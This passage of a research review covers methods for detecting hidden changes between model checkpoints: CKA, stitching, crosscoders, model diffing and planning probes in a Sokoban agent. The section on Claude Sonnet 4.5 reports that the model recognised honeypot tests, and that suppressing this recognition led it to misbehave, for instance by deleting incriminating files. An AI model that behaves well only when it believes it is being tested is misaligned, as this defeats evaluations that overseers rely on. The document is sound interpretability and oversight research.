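|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seed and layer | probe for question answering | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.76 |
| Seed and deleted components | probe for sentiment | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.87 |
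| Fine-tuning seed | accuracy on misleading sentence pairs | 0.55 | 0.46 | 0.57 |
| Pretraining and fine-tuning seeds | accuracy on antonyms | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.20 |
| Pretraining and fine-tuning seeds | accuracy on numerical questions | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.03 |

Procrustes distance was the most consistent measure, though its average over the language tests was only slightly higher than CKA's (0.58 against 0.56). The result for misleading sentence pairs is the most encouraging for detecting hidden shifts. The models tested on these pairs performed similarly on ordinary sentences, but their activations on those sentences partly predicted how differently they would behave on the misleading ones. None of the measures predicted much on antonyms and numerical questions.

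The updated survey by Klabunde and colleagues describes ReSi, a later benchmark of 24 measures on vision, language and graph networks, in which no measure did best overall. The measure with the best average on one test ranked anywhere from 1st to 18th depending on the model and data. Procrustes distance did much better or worse depending on how researchers normalised the activations. CKA can also give false alarms, because moving the activations for a single input far enough can bring the CKA of two otherwise identical representations almost to zero.

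### Does more drift mean a more important change?

The size of the drift is a poor guide to how much a model has learned. *RL's Razor* (2025) compared models that had reached similar accuracy on a new task. On a nearest-neighbour version of CKA, similarity to the original model was 0.94 after reinforcement learning but 0.56 after supervised fine-tuning. In *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (2026), which trained models to predict human preferences, the checkpoint that had drifted least was not the best one.

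Representation drift can also be largest in layers that are not the most important to a task. In *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models*, Li, Sen and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four models on sentiment classification, translation and question answering. They estimated which components mattered most to each task and checked these estimates by activation patching. Most of the layers containing the most important components were not the layers that had changed most. The larger changes may still have mattered, because the study measured each component's importance after fine-tuning, not how much that importance had changed. But an evaluator who inspected only the most changed layers could easily miss the components responsible for the behaviour.

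### Joining two networks together

Model stitching tests similarity by asking whether one network can use another's activations. A researcher joins the early layers of one network to the later layers of another, with a small trainable layer T between them:

output = later layers of B (T (early layers of A (input)))

Model stitching trains a transformation T to convert network A's activations into a form that network B can use, while both networks stay frozen. If the combined network performs well, the researcher counts the two representations as compatible. *Towards a Learning Theory of Representation Alignment* (2025) connects this test to similarity measures by showing that kernel alignment, the quantity behind CKA, can bound the error after stitching.

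Networks can be compatible without reasoning alike. *Model Stitching* (2023) reported high accuracy even after joining layers from quite different depths, and suggested that T might supply a representation that B does not normally receive but can still use to answer correctly.

Athanasiadis, Karmush and Felsberg (2026), in *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching*, build on Smith and colleagues' 2025 finding that networks relying on different visual cues can still stitch well. They trained one image classifier on ordinary photographs and another on photographs with an added pixel whose colour indicated the class. Without the pixel, the second classifier did little better than chance, yet standard stitching rated the deeper layers of the two networks as highly similar.

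To expose the difference, they started from random noise and generated images that network A represented almost exactly as it represented real photographs. They then trained T on these images, with B's responses to them as the target. If A uses only the pixel, an image can have nearly the same representation in A as a photograph of a cat without containing anything that B would classify as a cat. With this change, the measured similarity between the pixel-based classifier and the ordinary one fell to chance.

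This test is the most relevant of these to hidden shifts, because it can distinguish between networks that use different information to reach the same answers. Athanasiadis and colleagues have so far applied it only to image classifiers, and they acknowledge that there is no independent standard of functional similarity to check it against.

### Choosing a measure

| Question about two checkpoints | Suitable measure |
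|---|---|
| Will an existing probe still work? | drift along the probe's own direction, then a new test on labelled examples |
| Has the arrangement of the activations changed, apart from rotation? | Procrustes distance, with CKA as a check on the largest directions |
| Is the same information still available to a new linear probe? | CCA with many more inputs than neurons, or a refitted probe |
| Can one checkpoint's later layers use the other's activations? | stitching |
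| Do both checkpoints rely on the same information? | stitching with generated images, so far only for image classifiers |
| Has the computation changed? | interventions such as activation patching |

A low drift score is weak evidence that nothing has changed, particularly if it comes from one measure or one layer. A high score is a reason to look more closely, but researchers cannot tell from it which property changed. To find out, they need to compare individual features, for example with crosscoders, which learn a shared dictionary of features for several checkpoints.

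## What does comparing features across checkpoints reveal?

Model diffing means comparing two models, or two checkpoints of one model, to find how their internals differ. Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, liken it to version control, which lets programmers read only the changes to a program instead of rereading all of it. To list such changes, researchers have to break each checkpoint's activations into features and work out which features correspond.

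### Sparse autoencoders

Features are hard to separate because a network represents more of them than a layer has dimensions, which is called superposition. According to *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026), some feature directions must then overlap, so reading along one also picks up other active features. This interference is weaker when few features are active at once.

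A sparse autoencoder relies on this sparsity. It is a small network that learns to rebuild a layer's activations x from a short list of active features:

f = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)
reconstruction of x = W_dec f + b_dec

Here f lists the strengths of many thousands of possible features, and ReLU sets negative values to zero. Each column of W_dec is the direction of one feature. Training minimises the reconstruction error plus a penalty on the total strength of the features. Researchers then label each feature by reading the texts that activate it most, or have a language model write the labels.

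A convincing label does not show that the network uses the feature. Shi and colleagues cite work in which sparse autoencoders whose directions had barely moved from their random starting values scored close to fully trained ones on several common tests.

Suppose a team trains a separate sparse autoencoder on each of two checkpoints. Feature 4,000 in one dictionary does not correspond to feature 4,000 in the other, because the order is arbitrary. Matching features by direction fails if the activations have rotated between checkpoints. The dictionaries may also divide the same information differently, with one feature for plural nouns in the first and separate features for people, animals and tools in the second. The team would then report one lost feature and three new ones, even if the network had not changed.

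Reusing one autoencoder on both checkpoints avoids the mismatch, but every feature works like a frozen probe. It measures a fixed direction whose meaning may have changed. The dictionary may also have no entry for a feature that formed later.

### One dictionary for several checkpoints

A crosscoder learns one dictionary from the activations of both checkpoints on the same text. Each feature has a single strength on each input but a separate direction for each checkpoint:

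f = ReLU(W_enc,1 x₁ + W_enc,2 x₂ + b_enc)
reconstruction of x₁ = W_dec,1 f + b₁
reconstruction of x₂ = W_dec,2 f + b₂

In the original version, training minimises:

loss = squared error for x₁ + squared error for x₂ + Σᵢ fᵢ × (‖dᵢ,₁‖ + ‖dᵢ,₂‖)

Here dᵢ,₁ and dᵢ,₂ are the directions of feature i in the two checkpoints. If further training only rotates the activations, the crosscoder can learn a rotated direction of the same length for the later checkpoint. The feature would then correctly count as unchanged, whereas a frozen probe might fail.

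If a feature does not help to rebuild the earlier checkpoint's activations, training shrinks its direction there towards zero. Researchers measure this with the relative decoder norm:

Rᵢ = ‖dᵢ,₂‖ / (‖dᵢ,₁‖ + ‖dᵢ,₂‖)

A value near 0.5 means the checkpoints share the feature, a value near 1 means the feature is new, and a value near 0 means it was lost. For example, lengths of 0.1 and 1.9 give 0.95, which indicates a new feature.

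The penalty on length can also make an old feature look new. If a single feature's true contribution to the activations is a, and the crosscoder learns a contribution of p, the loss is (a − p)² + p. This is lowest at p = a − 0.5, or at p = 0 if a is below 0.5. If the true contribution grows from 0.4 to 2 between checkpoints, the crosscoder learns 0 and 1.5. R is then 1, whereas the true contributions would give 2/2.4, or 0.83, so an evaluator would conclude that a mechanism had appeared when it had only become stronger.

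*Delta-Crosscoder* (Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work that found this kind of shrinkage and also found that crosscoders sometimes split one shared concept into separate features for each model. Both this paper and Jiralerspong and Bricken's therefore replace the penalty with BatchTopK, which keeps only the strongest activations in each batch and does not penalize length.

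### Features that changed after accuracy levelled off

Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025), in *Crosscoding Through Time*, used crosscoders to follow features through pretraining. They studied versions of Pythia, OLMo and the multilingual model BLOOM with about a billion parameters. They tested subject–verb agreement, where the model reads the start of a sentence and should prefer the verb form that fits the subject.

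They chose checkpoints where accuracy or the middle layer's activations had changed noticeably. For Pythia, these came after 128 million, 1 billion, 4 billion and 286 billion tokens. Accuracy rose from near chance to above 90 per cent by 4 billion tokens and then stayed stable. They trained crosscoders with 16,384 features on two or three checkpoints at a time, using text from each model's own training data.

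The relative decoder norm shows how strongly a feature is present at each checkpoint, but not whether the model uses it for a particular task. Bayazit and colleagues therefore estimated what would happen if they deleted the feature:

m = log p(wrong verb) − log p(correct verb)
indirect effect = m after deletion − m before deletion

Suppose a model gives the correct verb a probability of 0.8 and the wrong verb 0.2, and deleting a feature changes these to 0.6 and 0.4. Then m, the natural log of the wrong verb's probability divided by the correct verb's, rises from −1.39 to −0.41, so the indirect effect is 0.98. If deleting the same feature at an earlier checkpoint has an indirect effect of 0.11, the later checkpoint accounts for 0.98/(0.98 + 0.11), or 90 per cent, of the total. Bayazit and colleagues call this share the relative indirect effect. With three checkpoints, each feature has three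 shares that add up to 1.

These are some of the features they found in Pythia:

| What activates the feature | 1 billion tokens | 4 billion | 286 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| the word piece "-ans", as in "vans" | 0.53 | 0.33 | 0.15 |
| the singular noun "woman" | 0.55 | 0.10 | 0.34 |
| plural nouns for people, such as "students" | 0.02 | 0.68 | 0.30 |
| nouns formed from verbs, such as "reactions" | 0.00 | 0.18 | 0.82 |
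| prepositions | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.99 |

As training progressed, the model relied less on features for particular words and word pieces and more on features for grammatical categories. Its accuracy was about the same at 4 billion and 286 billion tokens. Many of the most influential features mattered at both checkpoints, but others mattered almost exclusively at one. In OLMo, new features for abstract categories, such as plural nouns for jobs, continued to emerge up to 3 trillion tokens, although accuracy had mostly levelled off by 33 billion.

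BLOOM changed in a similar way. After 6 billion training tokens, it often had separate features for the same grammatical role in different languages. Later checkpoints used more features that worked across languages, including one for words meaning "boss". The most influential features for different languages overlapped significantly more at 341 billion tokens than at 55 billion, though the model performed similarly at both checkpoints. Hindi and Arabic shared fewer features with the other languages.

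This is good evidence that the features a model relies on can change while its score stays the same, but weaker evidence that the model has learned a new algorithm. Tigges and colleagues found that attention heads in Pythia swapped roles while the algorithm stayed the same, and features might also change without changing the algorithm. A model that goes from recognising "woman" to recognising singular nouns in general may still choose the verb in the same way, using better organised information.

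The measure ignores the sign of each effect, so a feature that helped at one checkpoint and hurt at another would look shared. Bayazit and colleagues also estimated most effects from gradients instead of deleting every feature, and they acknowledge that labelling features by hand is subjective. They studied only one layer. Training a crosscoder on three checkpoints took about 12 hours on an A100 graphics processor.

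Feature labels could be a particular problem for detecting planning. If the maze network moved from lookup to search, a crosscoder might find new features for squares reachable in two steps, three steps and so on. These features would activate at scattered positions in many mazes, and someone who judged them by the examples that activate them most could easily dismiss them as noise.

### Small changes that crosscoders miss

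Fine-tuning on a narrow topic often changes activations only slightly and on few inputs, even when it changes behaviour a great deal. Crosscoders tend to miss such changes because they are trained to reduce reconstruction error, and capturing a frequent feature shared by both models reduces that error far more than capturing a rare feature of one model.

Jiralerspong and Bricken addressed this with a dedicated feature crosscoder, which reserves some features for each model. It uses these features to rebuild only that model's activations, so training the crosscoder cannot turn them into shared features. They tested it on artificial data with 2,048 known concepts, 102 of which belonged to only one of two simulated models. It recovered more of the 102 than a standard crosscoder, but it also usually raised more false alarms, sometimes by labelling a shared concept as exclusive. They argue that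 an auditor should accept this trade, since missing a dangerous feature is worse than checking a harmless one. But with a new checkpoint to examine every few hours, checking the false alarms would soon take a lot of work.

Delta-Crosscoder instead trains part of the dictionary to predict the difference between the two models' activations:

extra loss = ‖(x₂ − x₁) − (W_dec,2 − W_dec,1) f_Δ‖²

Here f_Δ contains only the 80 per cent of features that Kassem and colleagues did not set aside as shared. To make the difference easier to find, they had both models answer ordinary prompts, then ran each model on both sets of answers. Because the two models wrote different answers, the text itself contained traces of the fine-tuning.

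Delta-Crosscoder was tested on ten models that other researchers had fine-tuned, each to have a known quirk. One had learned false facts about baking, and another had come to prefer cats after training on number sequences. In each of the ten models, Delta-Crosscoder found a feature that affected the relevant behaviour. An earlier fix to the crosscoder method succeeded on six models, and standard BatchTopK crosscoders succeeded on at most five.

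Some of these features may not have been new. When Kassem and colleagues added the baking feature to the original model's activations, it agreed that professional bakers preheat their ovens to 450°F, a claim it normally rejected. Adding a feature linked to emergent misalignment, in which narrow training on bad advice makes a model misbehave more widely, had a comparable effect. Kassem and colleagues conclude that the original model already had the capability for misalignment and that fine-tuning activated it. It may also be that a strong enough push towards a topic changes what any model says about it.

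Kassem and colleagues checked for false discoveries by comparing two identical copies of a Llama model. All the relative norms stayed between 0.492 and 0.506, and no feature stood out. The result is reassuring, but the test was easy because identical models have identical activations. Evaluators who compare checkpoints also need the placebo controls that Ciaperoni and colleagues call for.

### Can simpler methods find the same differences?

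Reading two models' answers may be enough to find how their behaviour differs. *Simple LLM Baselines Are Competitive for Model Diffing* (Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues, 2026) compares two ways of doing this. In the simpler one, a language model describes how each pair of answers differs, and the method groups similar descriptions and summarises each group. The other passes the answers through a separate "reader" model with a sparse autoencoder and finds the features that appear more often in one model's answers.

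Kempf and colleagues generated hypotheses from 1,000 real user prompts and tested them on 500 others. The feature-based method and the simpler one were about equally accurate, but the simpler one gave more useful descriptions. When the researchers compared two versions of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, the simpler method showed that the newer version used more tables, while the feature-based method showed that it used more vertical bars and hyphens, the characters that make up a table. With a model fine-tuned to give risky financial advice, both methods detected the harmful advice, but only the simpler one detected that the answers had become much shorter (68 tokens on average instead of 496).

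Neither method looked inside the models, so the result isn't evidence against crosscoders. It does show that an evaluator looking for changes in behaviour should try the cheaper method first. Both methods failed on a model fine-tuned to assume, without saying so, that its user was female, because the assumption never appeared in its answers to the test prompts. Reading answers would also fail to reveal an internal shift that leaves behaviour unchanged.

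Comparing the probabilities that models give to possible next tokens can reveal more than comparing their answers. *Diff Mining* (Kocher, West and colleagues, 2026) ran an original and a fine-tuned model on ordinary web text and counted which tokens gained the most probability. After a model is fine-tuned on documents about cake, words such as "cake" and "culinary" can gain probability even in unrelated text, though the model may never write them there. The method found more relevant tokens than one based on average differences in activations, including when the fine-tuning data contained twice as much ordinary text as text on the topic. In models with deliberately implanted biases, it found signs of about a third of the biases. Because the method depends on output probabilities, it would miss a change in the model's internal computation that left those probabilities the same.

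### The case of Claude Sonnet 4.5

Before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5, a large commercial model, Anthropic used model diffing to compare a checkpoint from early in post-training (the stages after pretraining) with the final model. The comparison appears in the model's *System Card* (2025), the safety report that accompanied its release.

Anthropic trained a single sparse autoencoder on the middle layer of one post-training checkpoint and reused it on the others. It first checked that the reconstruction error and the number of active features stayed stable, which makes it less likely that the autoencoder had stopped fitting the model. Then, to compare two checkpoints, it ran both on the same test prompts and ranked the features by how much their average activation had grown.

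Some of the prompts were honeypots, invented scenarios that give a model an opportunity to misbehave, for example by deleting evidence against itself. On the tests of misbehaviour, four features of particular interest were among those that grew most:

- fake or suspicious content, which makes tokens such as "fraud" more likely;
- fictional content;
- machine-generated text;
- discussions of AI safety and the rationalist movement.

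The feature for fake or suspicious content grew more than any other on the main honeypot set. Anthropic measured features only on the prompts in that set, so the growth could not come from the model's own remarks about being tested. Features changed very little on ordinary documents and a lot on ordinary chat questions, though mostly in ways related to conversation format.

This suggested that the model had become better at recognising artificial tests. The ranking did not depend on that idea, but Anthropic's researchers had to judge which features were worth pursuing, because the top-ten lists also contained features for word fragments, colons in data files and sexual roleplay.

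### Amplifying the difference between checkpoints

Anthropic also used logit diff amplification, which exaggerates the difference between two models' outputs. Logits are the scores that a model gives to each possible next token before it turns them into probabilities. The method generates text from:

amplified logits = new logits + α × (new logits − old logits)

Setting α to 0 gives the new model, and setting it to −1 gives the old one. Setting it to 1 applies the change from old to new a second time. If the odds of one token over another rose from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100, this setting raises them to 1 in 10, so a rare behaviour becomes common enough to notice.

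With Claude Sonnet 4 as the old model, amplification made Sonnet 4.5 say more often that a scenario was a test, and often say so earlier in its answer. In one case, only the amplified version mentioned a test, which suggests that the suspicion was already present in Sonnet 4.5's token probabilities. Amplification also made the model blunter, probably because training had made it less inclined to flatter users.

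The method works only over a limited range of amplification strengths. Kocher and colleagues point out that if the relevant tokens are very unlikely to begin with, the amplification needed to make them appear may make the text incoherent.

### Does recognising a test make the model behave better?

On 100 honeypot prompts, Sonnet 4.5 said it was being tested more than 80 per cent of the time and never took a misaligned action. Its good behaviour might therefore have depended on recognising the tests. Anthropic investigated this by weakening the relevant representations:

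new activations = h − s × v

Here v is a direction related to recognising tests, and s sets the strength of the change. Anthropic tried the four features above, six others on themes such as fantasy and living in a simulation, and four directions calculated from pairs of contrasting prompts. In one pair, one prompt described the assistant as being tested and the other described it as talking with a user.

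Inhibiting any of the 14 directions made the model mention tests less often. Inhibiting some of them also raised the rate of misaligned actions from 0 to at most 8 or 9 per cent, though most rates were 5 per cent or lower. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in about 11 per cent of the same scenarios without any intervention.

As a control, Anthropic inhibited ten random features at the same strength as the chosen ones. This reduced mentions of testing less than inhibiting the chosen features did, and it produced no misaligned actions, so disturbing the model does not by itself explain the result. The size of the effect is uncertain because, with 100 prompts, a rate of 1 per cent is a single response.

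The effect also varied between tests:

| Test | Mentioned being tested | Misaligned actions, normally | Misaligned actions, after inhibition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honeypots | over 80% | 0% | up to 8–9% |
| Research sabotage | 100% | 0% | up to a few per cent |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% |

Claude Sonnet 4's rate on the research sabotage test was over 40 per cent. If Sonnet 4.5 had improved only because it recognised the test, inhibiting that recognition should have brought its rate much closer to Sonnet 4's.

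Anthropic repeated the experiment on an earlier checkpoint of Sonnet 4.5, which mentioned tests less often than the final model and occasionally misbehaved without intervention. Inhibition increased misaligned actions more in this checkpoint than in the final model, in some cases to a higher rate than Claude Sonnet 4's on the honeypots. Anthropic concludes that recognising tests probably accounts for some of the improvement during training, but that the model also improved in other ways.

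In 50 longer conversations with an automated auditor, inhibiting the feature for fake or suspicious content increased several kinds of concerning behaviour much more than inhibiting random features did. In one conversation, the model trained a classifier on user data marked as off limits, while acknowledging that this broke the rules. The model mostly misbehaved by following harmful instructions, and it did not start pursuing harmful goals of its own.

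Inhibition experiments show the effect of deliberately changing a direction, so Anthropic also looked at natural variation. It sampled ten responses from the earlier checkpoint for each honeypot prompt. Among responses that did not mention a test, the four features predicted misalignment only slightly better than chance, so they explain little of why the model misbehaved in some responses and not others.

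The system card gives other reasons for caution. Anthropic chose the strength of each intervention by trial and error, and inhibition may have impaired the model's reasoning. A direction might also represent both recognising tests and behaving ethically, so that inhibiting it would weaken both, though ethics did not appear in the labels or prompts. Even if the interpretation is right, the model need not have been deceiving anyone, because recognising a test might have reminded it of its principles.

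The final model usually said when it suspected a test, so much of this change was visible in its behaviour, but not how much the suspicion affected its actions. In one honeypot, the model refused to delete incriminating files without mentioning a test, but deleted them when Anthropic inhibited the direction that represents being tested. The final model's score of 0 out of 100 alone would not have shown a developer that its good behaviour depended partly on recognising the tests.

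### Later system cards

Two months later, Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5 repeated both parts of the study, with less clear results. On several tests of misbehaviour, a feature for narrative storytelling was among those that had grown most during post-training. This might mean the model increasingly treated the scenarios as fiction, but Anthropic says the significance of these trends is unclear.

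In the model after Sonnet 4.5, inhibiting directions related to testing again caused a modest rise in misaligned behaviour in the automated audits, but random features, used as a control, had a similar, weaker effect. Anthropic concludes that some of the rise, though probably not all, came from pushing the model into unusual states. The control therefore supports this result much less clearly than it supported the Sonnet 4.5 result.

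Anthropic also tracked selected features through part of reinforcement learning and found no substantial increase in those for deception or recognising tests. One feature for goal-directed AI behaviour was often active on a prompt that encouraged the model to maximise its score. On its own, this is weak evidence of consequentialist reasoning, because such a feature can also be active when the model is only processing text about goal-seeking.

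By 2026, Anthropic was also measuring whether a model recognised that something was grading its work. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two configurations of the same underlying model, reports that this awareness increased during training and was lower in deployment settings. The model did not always mention this awareness. Steering against it changed how the model communicated in coding tasks.

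For Claude Sonnet 5's *System Card* (2026), Anthropic projected the model's activations onto three directions chosen in advance, related to testing, monitoring and behaving differently when observed. The combined score separated fully invented scenarios from real coding sessions, but could not separate real sessions from scenarios built out of them. Measurements like these take less work than searching through thousands of features, but they can find only what researchers already have in mind.

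### Following one trait with persona vectors

Persona vectors apply the same idea to a character trait, such as a tendency to flatter users. To make one, a researcher collects responses that show the trait and responses that do not, then subtracts the average activations of the second group from those of the first. She can then run every checkpoint on a fixed set of inputs and calculate:

trait score = (v · average activation) / ‖v‖

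A rising score suggests that fine-tuning is moving the model towards the trait, perhaps before its answers clearly show it. But the activations could also have drifted along the persona vector v for some other reason, so the researcher should check whether steering along v still changes the trait at the later checkpoint.

Jiralerspong and Bricken extracted persona vectors for evil, hallucination and sycophancy from a Llama model. They used their crosscoder to translate the sycophancy vector for a Qwen model, and adding the translated vector to Qwen made it sycophantic too. The experiment shows that the vector can influence behaviour, but does not test whether it can track a trait through training.

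They also compared the vectors with all 131,072 features in the crosscoder's dictionary. The closest match to the sycophancy vector had a cosine similarity of only 0.38, where 1 means the same direction, so that feature accounts for about 14 per cent of the vector's squared length. If sycophancy grew during fine-tuning, the change might therefore be spread over so many features that none reached the top of a ranked list, even if the persona vector's score rose clearly.

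## Has planning been seen to emerge inside a network?

Researchers have watched planning develop in at least one kind of small network, an agent trained to play the puzzle game Sokoban. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush and colleagues decided beforehand what a plan should contain, rather than searching a dictionary of features for anything that resembled one. They tested whether the finished agent had such a plan, then went back through its checkpoints to see when plans appeared.

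### The puzzle and the agent

In Sokoban, the player walks around an 8-by-8 grid with walls and pushes four boxes onto four targets. The player can't pull boxes, so a box in a corner stays there, and one careless push can make the puzzle unsolvable. So whether a first move is good often depends on much later moves.

The agent is model-free, meaning it learns which moves to make from rewards and has no built-in simulator of the game. Other systems, such as MuZero, plan by running a hand-designed search algorithm on an explicit model of the game. Guez and colleagues introduced the agent's architecture, the Deep Repeated ConvLSTM (DRC), in 2019. The network has three layers, each with a memory that holds 32 numbers for every square of the board. Each layer updates a square's numbers using those of neighbouring squares. The whole stack runs three times before each move, and each run is called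 a tick. After 250 million moves of training, the agent solved 97.3 per cent of new puzzles like those it had trained on.

DRC agents also solve more of the harder puzzles if researchers make them stand still for a few steps first. They might be using these steps to work out a route, but the improvement alone does not prove it.

Bush and colleagues count an agent as planning if it meets three criteria:

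1. It forms plans, which are sequences of possible future actions.
2. It evaluates them by predicting their consequences.
3. The plans influence what it does.

### Reading routes from the activations

For each square of the board, Bush and colleagues defined two properties: the direction from which the agent will next step onto the square, and the direction in which it will next push a box off it. Each property has five possible values: up, down, left, right and never. They found the correct values by letting the agent play to the end, then trained linear probes to predict them from the 32 numbers that a layer holds for that square.

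Most squares have the value "never", so a probe could be highly accurate by always predicting it. Bush and colleagues therefore used the macro F1 score. For each value, F1 combines the share of the probe's predictions that are correct with the share of true cases that it finds, and macro F1 is the average over the five values. Averaging the scores they report for each value gives:

| What the probe reads | Agent's steps | Box pushes |
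|---|---|---|
| Layer 1, one square | 0.80 | 0.87 |
| Layer 2, one square | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| Layer 3, one square | 0.85 | 0.87 |
| Raw board, one square | 0.23 | 0.25 |
| Raw board, 3-by-3 patch | 0.46 | 0.52 |

The raw-board baselines show that the probes were not working out the routes themselves. But these baselines are easy to beat, because the agent's memory of a small patch of the board can contain information about distant walls and targets that the patch itself lacks. As with the lookup program for mazes, being able to read a route from the agent's memory does not show how the agent chose it.

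### Does the agent evaluate its plans?

When Bush and colleagues drew the decoded directions on the board, the directions formed connected routes from boxes to targets. Over successive ticks, the routes grew forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, and several often grew at once. This resembles bidirectional search, in which two partial routes meet in the middle.

The agent also revised its routes. In one example, it first planned to push a box down a corridor, which would have cut it off from another box and target, but within a few ticks it switched to a longer route. When the researchers added a wall across a planned route mid-game, the agent found a way around it, as the search program for mazes does. It was less reliable when they removed a wall to open a shortcut, keeping to the old route in two of the five examples they show.

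These examples are suggestive, but Bush and colleagues selected them and describe this part of their evidence as qualitative. Their measurements of thinking time are more systematic. Over five thinking steps, or 15 ticks, the decoded plans became better at predicting the agent's later actions. The researchers also built puzzles in which the tempting first push blocks a corridor that has another box at its far end. The agent solved at least half of the puzzles with a corridor of length 2 without extra thinking time, but needed three thinking steps to solve at least half of those with a corridor of length 14. A search that spreads backwards from the far end would also need more time for a longer corridor.

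### Rewriting the plan

To test the third criterion, Bush and colleagues edited the agent's memory. A probe has one list of weights, w, for each value, and adding it to the activations g at a square pushes the agent towards representing that value:

new g = g + w

They built 200 puzzles in which the agent could walk a short or long route, and 200 in which it could push a box along a short or long route. Without edits, the agent chose the short route. They added the vector for "never" to squares on the short route, and the vector for the correct direction to the first square of the long route. An edit counted as a success only if the agent solved the puzzle by the long route. As a control, they repeated the edits with random vectors of similar size.

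| Layer edited | Agent routes | Random control | Box routes | Random control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The controls succeeded surprisingly often, and their results varied widely. For agent routes, the standard deviation across the five random probes was at least about as large as the mean. This is probably because the puzzles offer only two sensible routes, so almost any disturbance that diverts the agent from the shorter one can count as a success. The clearest comparison is for box routes in the third layer, where the success rate was 80.6 per cent, against 4.1 per cent for the controls.

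The edits gave the agent only the first square of the long route, and it worked out the rest. In another set of 200 puzzles, the agent solved none without thinking steps, but editing one or two squares of its plan let it solve many of them without those steps. This is strong evidence that the plans influence behaviour. It is weaker evidence that the agent evaluates its plans, because the edits changed the route itself and not a separate prediction of where the route would lead.

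### When the plans appeared during training

Bush and colleagues saved a checkpoint every million moves for the first 50 million moves of training. For each checkpoint, they trained new probes and measured how many more of 1,000 medium-difficulty puzzles the agent solved when given five thinking steps. Decodable plans emerged mostly at the start of this period. Checkpoints with more decodable plans also gained more from thinking time, and this held for all three layers.

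But the probe scores are hard to compare between checkpoints, because each checkpoint generated its own games and the correct answers depended on what that version of the agent went on to do. An early agent that wanders about is harder to predict than a competent one, even with a good probe. Some of the rise in the scores could therefore reflect more predictable behaviour instead of better plans. Bush and colleagues had good reason to retrain the probes, because the correct answers changed with the agent, so the study does not show whether a frozen probe would have detected the change.

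A second measurement avoids part of this problem. At each checkpoint, Bush and colleagues compared the decoded plan's accuracy after the first and fifteenth ticks of thinking time. Both figures come from the same agent in the same games, so an improvement between them is better evidence that the agent is working something out. This improvement also appeared early in training, at about the same time as the benefit from thinking steps.

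The evidence about timing is still correlational. Many things improve in the first 50 million moves, and the reported interventions were all done on fully trained agents. Repeating them at each checkpoint would show when the plans began to control behaviour, which may have been later than when they became decodable. The agent's performance was also changing, so although the study shows that researchers can follow a planning mechanism as it develops, it doesn't show that they could detect one developing while behaviour stayed the same.

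Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, tracked how much extra thinking time helped the agent over a much longer period, about 2 billion moves of training. Most of the benefit appeared within the first 70 million moves. On hard puzzles it grew slightly until about 200 million and then stayed level, while on medium puzzles it slowly declined. Without extra time, the agent solved 47.9 per cent of medium puzzles at 100 million moves and 76.6 per cent at the end of training. Taufeeque and colleagues speculate that the agent learned to decide for itself when to stop and think.

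There is good evidence that the agent pauses to plan. It sometimes walks in a circle without touching a box, even though every step reduces its reward. Its decoded plans improved faster during these circles than at other times, and forcing it to take six thinking steps at the start of a puzzle removed about 75 per cent of the early circles. An evaluator who measures planning by how much extra thinking time helps could therefore see that benefit fade while the agent is still planning.

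### How the weights build a route

Taufeeque and colleagues also tested the plans on harder, standard puzzles. Their probe for box pushes predicted more than 90 per cent of them 50 steps ahead. Editing the plan for a box changed its direction as intended 49.3 per cent of the time, or 82.5 per cent if any of the three alternative directions counted. Edits to the agent's own route worked only 7.1 per cent of the time, although they had been the more successful kind in Bush and colleagues' experiment. The puzzles probably explain much of the difference. While the agent is pushing a box, the plan for the box largely determines where the agent walks, but Bush and colleagues had built puzzles in which the agent had to choose where to walk.

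The 2024 study found little sign that the agent met the second criterion. It found no representation of how good each plan was, and no evidence that the agent held several plans at once and chose between them. Taufeeque and colleagues concluded, with low confidence, that the agent did not search explicitly.

A later analysis of the weights changed this picture. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, found that individual channels, each holding one number per square, represent movement in a particular direction. They call these path channels. The weights between them build a route in four steps:

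1. The input weights activate the first squares of possible routes, next to boxes and targets.
2. Other weights extend each route a square at a time, forwards from boxes and backwards from targets. They favour straight lines over turns.
3. Walls and other obstacles contribute negative activity. The weights that extend routes also carry this activity back along a blocked route and erase it.
4. Where two routes leave a box in different directions, each suppresses the other until the stronger one wins.

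To check the last step, the researchers built a puzzle with two equally good routes. Both were active at first, and then one became inactive. When they deleted the weights connecting the "down" and "right" channels, both routes stayed active. In a broader test, they erased the memory of all 59 path channels, and the share of puzzles solved fell by 57.6 per cent. It fell by 10.5 per cent when they erased the memory of the other 37 channels, and by 41.3 per cent when they did the same to 37 path channels chosen at random.

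So the agent considers more than one route at a time, which the earlier probes had not revealed. It also evaluates routes in a limited way. Its weights encode part of a model of the game, namely where each move leads and which moves are impossible. But the strength of a route's activity does not reflect its length. The agent usually takes the shorter route because that route connects the box to the target first, and the researchers used this to make the agent take the longer of two routes.

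Taufeeque and colleagues argue that the agent is a mesa-optimiser, a learned system that pursues a goal through its own internal reasoning. That seems fair for this agent, though its goal is to connect boxes to targets and its reasoning is a competition between possible routes.

Path channels were also better targets for editing than probes. Changing the channels for the agent's own movement redirected it 53.2 per cent of the time, compared with 20.7 per cent for the equivalent probe. The probes had given weight to channels that only correlated with the plan, so such a probe's reading could change when one of those channels changed, even if the plan stayed the same.

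The researchers found the same kinds of weights in four other networks trained from different random seeds. All this work was on finished networks, but the strength of the weights that extend routes could serve as a progress measure during training. Computing it requires no games, so it would avoid the problem of inputs that differ between checkpoints. As with excluded loss in grokking, someone would first have to work out the mechanism in the finished network.

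### Look-ahead in a chess network

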